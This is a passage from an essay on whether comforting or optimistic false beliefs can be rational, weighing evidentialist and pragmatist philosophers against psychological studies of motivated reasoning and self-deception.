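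The optimism may also come from doctors rather than self-deception. Doctors often give dying patients no estimate of how long they will live, or a more optimistic one than they privately believe. A patient who trusts such a doctor may be reasoning well from bad information. People who underestimated their risk of Huntington's disease had less excuse, since many could see their own symptoms.

### Who gains and who pays

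Researchers have measured many flattering errors without following what happened to the people who made them. The study of store managers who misremembered their rank, for example, didn't establish whether they were happier or earned less as a result. The table covers areas with at least some evidence about outcomes.

| Area | Who gains | Who pays | Period | Strength of the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
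| Thinking too well of oneself | The believer, who feels slightly better | Unclear | Mostly one moment, with ten longer studies | Weak to moderate: few researchers checked beliefs against facts |
| Impressing others | The believer, among strangers | The believer, who may seem cold; rivals who lose out | Seconds to a first meeting | Strong for brief persuasion, weak for long relationships |
| Household finances | Mild optimists, if anyone, and very little | Strong optimists, and pessimists even more | 18 years | Moderate: real forecasts and outcomes, but no random assignment |
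| Starting a business | Customers, and owners who value independence | Owners, who earn less | Years | Moderate: optimism measured before the business began |
| Work and saving | Moderate optimists, apparently | Extreme optimists | One survey | Weak: a snapshot, with no measure of well-being |
| Advanced cancer | Patients, if hope made their last months easier | Patients who chose harsh treatment, and whoever paid for it | Six months | Moderate for survival; feelings not measured |
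| Huntington's risk | Untested people, who can expect a healthy life | The same people and their families, if they fall ill unprepared | Ten years | Moderate: risk is measurable, but people chose whether to take the test |

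## The dispute over believing for practical reasons

Suppose again that a contract fixes what the company must do, so the only effect of overrating the ordering system would be to help the manager sleep. Evidentialists say that better sleep gives her no reason to believe the system has a 54% chance of working when the evidence supports 44%, because only evidence can be a reason for a belief. Pragmatists say that the benefits of a belief can be a reason to hold it, just as the benefits of exercise are a reason to exercise.

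### Clifford's shipowner and James's climber

In 1877 the mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who was about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship. The owner talked himself out of his doubts about the ship by recalling how many voyages she had survived. She sank, and he collected the insurance. Clifford held him guilty of the deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was sound, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. In Clifford's view, the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. He concluded that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe something on insufficient evidence.

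The story makes this rule look stronger than it is, since other people's lives depended on what the shipowner believed. Clifford thought that private beliefs matter too, because each lapse makes a person more credulous and sets a bad example. But if a comforting belief harmed nobody and weakened no good habits, this argument would give a pragmatist no reason to abandon it. Many later evidentialists therefore argue instead that benefits are the wrong kind of thing to be reasons for belief, whether or not the belief does any harm.

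Blaise Pascal made the most famous pragmatist argument in the seventeenth century. He reasoned that if God exists, believers gain infinite happiness, so even a small chance that God exists is worth more than anything they give up by believing. William James defended a more modest view in his 1896 lecture *The Will to Believe*. He thought people may let their hopes decide between two beliefs only if both seem possible to them, the matter is important, they cannot avoid choosing, and the evidence cannot settle it. The manager's case doesn't meet the last condition, because the auditor's report gives her good evidence about the system.

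James's main argument was that people have two aims when they form beliefs, to find truths and to avoid errors. Someone who believes nothing makes no errors but also misses every truth. The evidence cannot determine how much it matters to miss a truth or to believe an error, so James saw Clifford's rule as one possible attitude to risk, based on a fear of being fooled.

In another essay, James imagined a climber who can escape from a mountainside only by making a dangerous leap. Suppose he would succeed 80% of the time if he felt confident and 30% of the time if he doubted himself. The evidence would support whichever belief he held, that he will make it or that he will fall, but he has an excellent practical reason to prefer the first. An evidentialist can accept all of this, because the climber's confidence is itself evidence that he will succeed. Evidentialists face harder cases when a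 belief does a person good but remains improbable even once she holds it.

### Rewards as the wrong kind of reason

Lee (2024), in *An Epistemic-Practical Dilemma for Evidentialism*, explains the modern evidentialist position with the example of an evil demon who will exterminate the human race unless people admire him. People have a very good reason to make themselves admire him if they can, but the threat doesn't make him admirable. Evidentialists say the same about comforting beliefs. The manager's sleep gives her a reason to want to believe in the system, and perhaps to make herself believe in it, but it isn't a reason to believe.

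The philosopher Jonathan Way supports this by arguing that a reason must be able to serve as a premise in good reasoning, and "believing this would benefit me, so it is true" is plainly bad reasoning. Lee replies that this tests reasoning about what is true, while a practical reason should serve as a premise in reasoning about what to do. "Believing this would benefit me, so I should try to believe it" is not obviously a mistake.

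Susanna Rinard, one of the most radical recent pragmatists, argues that beliefs should be judged by the same standard as actions. If it is rational to wear a raincoat when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, the same should be true of holding a belief. On this view, evidence still matters a great deal, but only because people usually do better with accurate beliefs.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly (not the Thomas Kelly who investigated the flying-saucer group) argued in 2003 that epistemic rationality cannot be a kind of instrumental rationality. Suppose a woman doesn't want to know how a film ends, but a stranger leaving the cinema tells her. She now has strong evidence about the ending, so it would be unreasonable for her to believe that the film ends differently. But believing what the stranger said serves none of her goals, so her reason to believe it can't come from her goals.

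A radical pragmatist can insist that it would be rational for the woman to disbelieve the stranger if she could. Others reply that the goals that matter are the community's. People rely on each other for information, so everyone benefits if each person follows the evidence, even on subjects that don't interest them. That explains why her friends would want her to respect the evidence, but she could still ask why she should when it spoils her evening. Kelly's example is good evidence that there are two separate standards, but it doesn't settle what someone should do when the two conflict.

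### Believing on purpose

Even if the benefits of a belief could be reasons to hold it, people may be unable to believe for those reasons. Sullivan-Bissett writes in *Irrationality* that the purpose of a belief is to match the world, while the purpose of a desire is to make the world match it. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams used a similar idea to argue that nobody can believe things at will. If the manager could form a belief by deciding to, she could do so whether or not it was true, and she would know this. She could hardly think "The system has a 54% chance, and I picked that figure because it helps me sleep" and still regard 54% as her real estimate.

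Jonathan Bennett replied by imagining a community whose members can form beliefs at will but immediately forget that they have done so. This doesn't seem contradictory, so Williams's argument may show only that a person can't knowingly keep a belief that she chose without regard to its truth.

People can also influence their beliefs indirectly. Pascal advised readers who could not believe in God to behave as though they did, by taking holy water and having masses said, until belief came. The manager could spend her time with the system's supplier and stay away from the auditor. In Richard Feldman's simpler example, someone who will be paid for believing that the lights are on can switch them on. This makes the belief true as well, and the manager could likewise improve the system until its chance of working really is 54%.

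Kelly, in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, argues that whether beliefs brought about in such ways are rational depends on what the person bases them on, and that nobody bases a belief on its benefits. If the manager reads only the supplier's success stories, her wish to sleep explains why she reads them, but her belief is based on the stories, which are a biased sample. Rinard answers that evidence might merely make a belief possible, while the benefit is the person's reason for holding it, just as a pool makes it possible to swim but the swimmer's reason may be her health. But a swimmer can say that she swims for her health and keep swimming, whereas the manager would probably lose confidence in the system if she admitted that she believed in it for the sake of her sleep.

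She could get part of the benefit without believing anything false. A Syndicate symposium on the philosopher Patrick Bondy's work distinguishes belief from acceptance. Accepting a claim means treating it as true while deliberating, and a person can control whether to do so. On Monday evening the manager could accept for two hours that the system will work while she writes the new instructions. On Tuesday, when she plans the budget, she could go back to the 44% estimate. Acceptance would probably do more for her work than for her sleep.

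### A rational choice to become irrational

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a case in which a robber breaks into a man's house. The robber threatens to kill the man's children unless the man opens a safe, and will probably kill the whole family afterwards so that they can't identify him. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him completely irrational. He tells the robber to go ahead and kill his children because he loves them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber may as well leave.

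Parfit called this rational irrationality, a phrase that Caplan later used for errors that do the believer little harm. The man was rational to take the drug, but what he said and did under its influence was still irrational. Similarly, the manager's decision to acquire a false belief can be rational even if the belief isn't. Before the trial, her true chance of success was 50%, but she needed to believe it was 65% to make herself work on Monday evening. If a harmless pill could have given her that belief for one evening, she would have been rational to take it on Sunday, even though on Monday she would have believed something that the evidence didn't support.

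This defence applies only to people who make such a choice, not to those who drift into a comforting belief or whose minds produce one unconsciously, as in the optimal expectations model.

Lee agrees with the evidentialists that, strictly speaking, there are no practical reasons for belief, but thinks they still face a dilemma. In a case Lee takes from Roderick Firth, John Doe has an illness that usually kills. Suppose his chance of recovery is 10%, and would rise to 30% if he believed he would recover. If optimism is the only way to improve his chances, then from a practical point of view he ought to make himself believe he will recover. But recovery would still be unlikely, so by the epistemic standard he shouldn't believe it. Lee argues that, from the epistemic point of view, he therefore also ought not to bring the belief about, since he can meet that standard only if he doesn't.

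Lee thinks that evidentialists have no principled way to decide between these demands. The epistemic demand concerns what is true, while the practical one concerns what John should do to survive, so evidentialists can hardly say that the epistemic one wins. Such an unusual case also gives no one a reason to change the ordinary rules for either demand.

The weak point in Lee's argument is the claim that the epistemic standard applies to what John does as well as to what he believes. An evidentialist could compare that standard to grammar. A novelist who writes ungrammatical dialogue breaks the rules of grammar, but those rules don't determine whether to write the novel. Similarly, John's optimism would be a mistake by the rules of evidence, but whether the mistake is worth making depends on his other goals. If tripling his chance of survival requires a false belief, the mistake is surely worth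 making.

### Knowing which errors are safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, argued in *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)* (2007) that people who want to deceive themselves usually don't know enough to judge whether it is worthwhile. For example, a driver who overrates his skill feels relaxed but may not bother with a seat belt. To work out whether the comfort is worth the danger, he has to know how well he really drives. Once he knows that, it is too late to deceive himself, unless he can forget both the truth and the fact that he has forgotten it. If he stays biased without finding out, he isn't making a rational trade-off because he doesn't know what he is risking.

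This is a good objection to choosing false beliefs one at a time. It is weaker against adopting a general habit of optimism, which only requires knowing whether the habit does more good than harm on average. The earlier trade-off formula, ab − cb², shows when it might. Suppose each unit of bias b brings comfort a = 1. Suppose also that mistakes do moderate harm (c = 5) in nine out of ten matters, and ten times as much (c = 50) in the tenth.

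| Habit | Average net gain |
|---|---|
| Always accurate | 0 |
| 5 points too optimistic about everything | 0.026 |
| 10 points too optimistic about everything | 0.005 |
| 10 points too optimistic about ordinary matters, accurate about serious ones | 0.045 |

The last habit does best. To follow it, a person needs to know only which matters are serious, not the truth about each one, and she can often tell how serious a matter is from its subject. She might let herself be hopeful about parties, holidays and her singing, but not about medical symptoms, debts or driving.

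Yudkowsky's objection still has some force, because how serious a mistake would be can depend on the truth a person is avoiding. A woman who has persuaded herself that her chest pain is indigestion will treat it as an ordinary matter. Circumstances also change. Akerlof and Dickens's worker lost nothing by denying the danger of his job until safety equipment went on sale. A few disasters can cancel the benefits of habitual optimism. If one matter in a hundred were a thousand times as serious as the ordinary ones (c = 5,000), being 5 points too optimistic about everything would cause an average loss of about 0.10. And a person who knows that she always adds five points can subtract them again, so she has to avoid keeping track of the habit.

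Errors can also spread, because people have to adjust other beliefs to protect the one they want to keep. To stay 54% confident in the ordering system after the bad report, the manager could decide that the auditor is too harsh and gives working systems a bad report 30% of the time instead of 20%. Suppose he then reports badly on a new warehouse that she has no attachment to and had thought 60% likely to succeed. She should now think it 33% likely, but because she distrusts him she will think it 43% likely. Protecting her comforting belief about the ordering system has therefore distorted her decision about the warehouse.

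How far an error spreads depends on the excuse used to protect it. If she had blamed the busiest month for the trial's failure, her view of the warehouse would have stayed accurate. General excuses, such as "auditors exaggerate" or "experts are all biased", do more damage than specific ones. Experiments on motivated reasoning mostly measure the protected belief and not the beliefs connected to it, so they show little about how often errors spread.

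### When being wrong is expensive

Some philosophers accept that reasons for belief must concern truth, but think that practical stakes affect how much evidence a person needs. This view is called pragmatic encroachment. Gao, in *Self-deception and pragmatic encroachment*, sets out a version by Mark Schroeder that builds on the two kinds of mistake James described. According to Schroeder, it is rational to withhold a belief, even when the evidence favours it, if:

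cost of believing it falsely − cost of staying undecided > strength of the evidence for it

A NASA engineer may have fairly good evidence that an alloy will survive the heat of a shuttle flight. She should still suspend judgement, because astronauts will die if she is wrong and she has time to run more tests.

Gao argues that self-deception can count as rational under the same rule. Allison, a rich businesswoman, has good evidence that her husband is having an affair, but admitting it would badly hurt her pride. She is having an affair herself. If she believed he was unfaithful, she would sue for divorce, which would lead to an investigation of them both. If it then turned out that only she had been unfaithful, he would receive half her property. Suppose the evidence against him has a strength of 30, the harm to her from a false belief would be 100, and the harm from staying undecided is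 5. The difference between the two harms is 95, which is more than 30, so under Schroeder's rule it is rational for her to stay undecided. Yet her refusal to believe what the evidence shows looks like ordinary self-deception, which philosophers usually consider irrational. Gao's solution is that Allison falls short of ideal rationality but meets the standard for a mind with limited capacities.

Schroeder's rule supports comforting beliefs less than it first seems to. The rule counts the harm of being wrong, which Gao distinguishes from the pain of believing something unwelcome, since that pain is just as great when the belief is true. Allison's pride and her financial interests happen to favour the same attitude, but the rule would not help someone with only her pride at stake.

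Allison also doesn't need to stay undecided to protect her property. Suppose she is 90% sure of the affair, and suing for divorce would be worth $50,000 to her if her husband is unfaithful but lose her $1 million if he isn't. Suing would leave her $55,000 worse off on average, so she can accept that he is probably unfaithful and still not sue. Gao's defence works best for people who can't keep a 90% probability in mind for long and tend to settle a question one way or the other and then act on it.

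### False beliefs that lead to true ones

Lisa Bortolotti defends some irrational beliefs on the ground that they help people gain or keep knowledge. In *The Epistemic Innocence of Irrational Beliefs* (2020), she calls such a belief epistemically innocent if the help is important and no better-supported belief could have given the person the same help at the time. She has discussed a musician who was left paralysed by a car accident and insisted that his former partner still loved him, although she had cut off contact. The delusion, which later faded, may have protected him from a depression that would have made him withdraw from other people and lose the information they could give him.

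The manager might have a milder version of this excuse. If accepting at once that she had chosen badly would upset her so much that she stopped opening the auditor's e-mails, a week of blaming the busy month might leave her better informed in the end. But it's hard to show that she had no alternative, such as talking to a friend who could have helped her face the news.

Bortolotti claims only that such beliefs have a good side, not that they are justified, so she avoids an objection to stronger views. In an example from Richard Fumerton, an atheist scientist could get a research grant from a religious organisation only by coming to believe in God. The grant would lead to many true beliefs, but that doesn't make belief in God reasonable on the scientist's evidence. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, argues that any theory that bases what people ought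 to believe on the value of having true beliefs will justify implausible trade-offs.

### What most people think

Psychologists have often assumed that ordinary people are evidentialists. Kunda's "illusion of objectivity", for example, depends on people wanting to see their own reasoning as impartial. Recent experiments suggest that many people approve of some exceptions to evidentialism.

Cusimano and Lombrozo (2020), in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, gave 839 Americans one of six stories in which the evidence favours one belief and morality seems to favour another. In one story, police find cocaine in the room of a student's old friend. The friend asks the student to believe it isn't his, but other evidence suggests it is. Participants first estimated what a perfectly impartial AI would conclude from everything the student knew. They then said what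 the student ought to believe, and which estimates would be consistent with his evidence. The table shows the average probability participants gave to the more favourable outcome.

| What the person hopes, or has a moral reason to believe | AI's estimate | What the person ought to believe | Participants who went beyond what they thought the evidence allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| His marriage will last | 49% | 68% | 33% |
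| Her husband will survive cancer | 24% | 36% | 23% |
| An approaching Black man is not dangerous, in an area with many gang members | 30% | 39% | 14% |
| A badly behaved new pupil will behave well | 17% | 25% | 13% |
| A friend is innocent | 39% | 44% | 9% |
| An approaching woman is a surgeon, where most surgeons are men | 30% | 31% | 8% |

Overall, 53% of participants recommended a more favourable belief than the one they considered most accurate, and 17% recommended one more favourable than they thought the evidence allowed. The gap was largest for the marriage, where optimism might help bring about what the husband hopes for. But participants also recommended extra trust in the friend, even though no belief can change whether he is guilty. As Cusimano told PsyPost, these results show only that people think such reasoning would be right, not that they reason that way themselves.

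For *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) asked 347 people about their own beliefs on subjects such as God, free will and climate change. When participants said their evidence did not favour a claim, they still believed it 17% of the time. This rose to 43% for the fifth of claims they considered most morally valuable to believe, and they generally felt justified. Benefits to themselves, such as an easier life or being liked, made little difference once the researchers took moral value into account.

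This seems to contradict Williams, since these people kept beliefs that they admitted their evidence didn't support. But the 43% includes cases in which people thought the evidence was evenly balanced, where James would have allowed them to follow their hopes. Some may also have meant that they had faith in a claim or were committed to acting on it, not that they thought it probable. The result also doesn't support the manager, because participants did not accept benefits like sleeping well as reasons for belief.

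If people who approve of motivated reasoning do more of it, self-deception may explain less of it than psychologists have supposed. *Believe What You Will* (Jettinghoff, 2025) tested this in a series of studies that asked people how much accuracy, morality, emotions and loyalty to others should guide their beliefs about facts. The studies repeatedly found three groups. In a sample chosen to resemble the American population in sex, education and party, about 20% gave clear priority to accuracy, 49% approved of moral goals as well as accuracy, and 31% approved of emotional and social goals too.

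In two experiments with about 1,260 people each, participants took a test of analytic or emotional intelligence and received a false score 20 percentile points above or below what they had expected. They rated how useful the skill was before and after. On average, those with good scores came to value the skill more than those with bad scores did, much as Drobner and Goerg's participants decided that a test they had done badly on mattered less. Jettinghoff found this bias only in the group that approved of emotional and social goals.

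Two later experiments gave a different result. Participants read anecdotes and opinions about why Black Americans are more likely to be in prison than white Americans, and said whether each was evidence that a perfectly logical person would use. All three groups were more likely to count an anecdote as evidence if it supported their own view. The people who approved of emotional and social goals were the least biased, and those who gave priority to accuracy were about as biased as those who approved of moral goals. The only question that predicted more bias was a more specific one in the second experiment. People who said it was right to let their moral values influence their answers in that task were more biased than the rest.

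So people who approve of biased reasoning are not always more biased. When they are, approval may not be the cause, because participants answered questions about their standards after the tests. Someone who had just decided that analytic intelligence was overrated might then have been more willing to say that feelings should influence beliefs. A better experiment would ask people about their standards several weeks before giving them unwelcome news.
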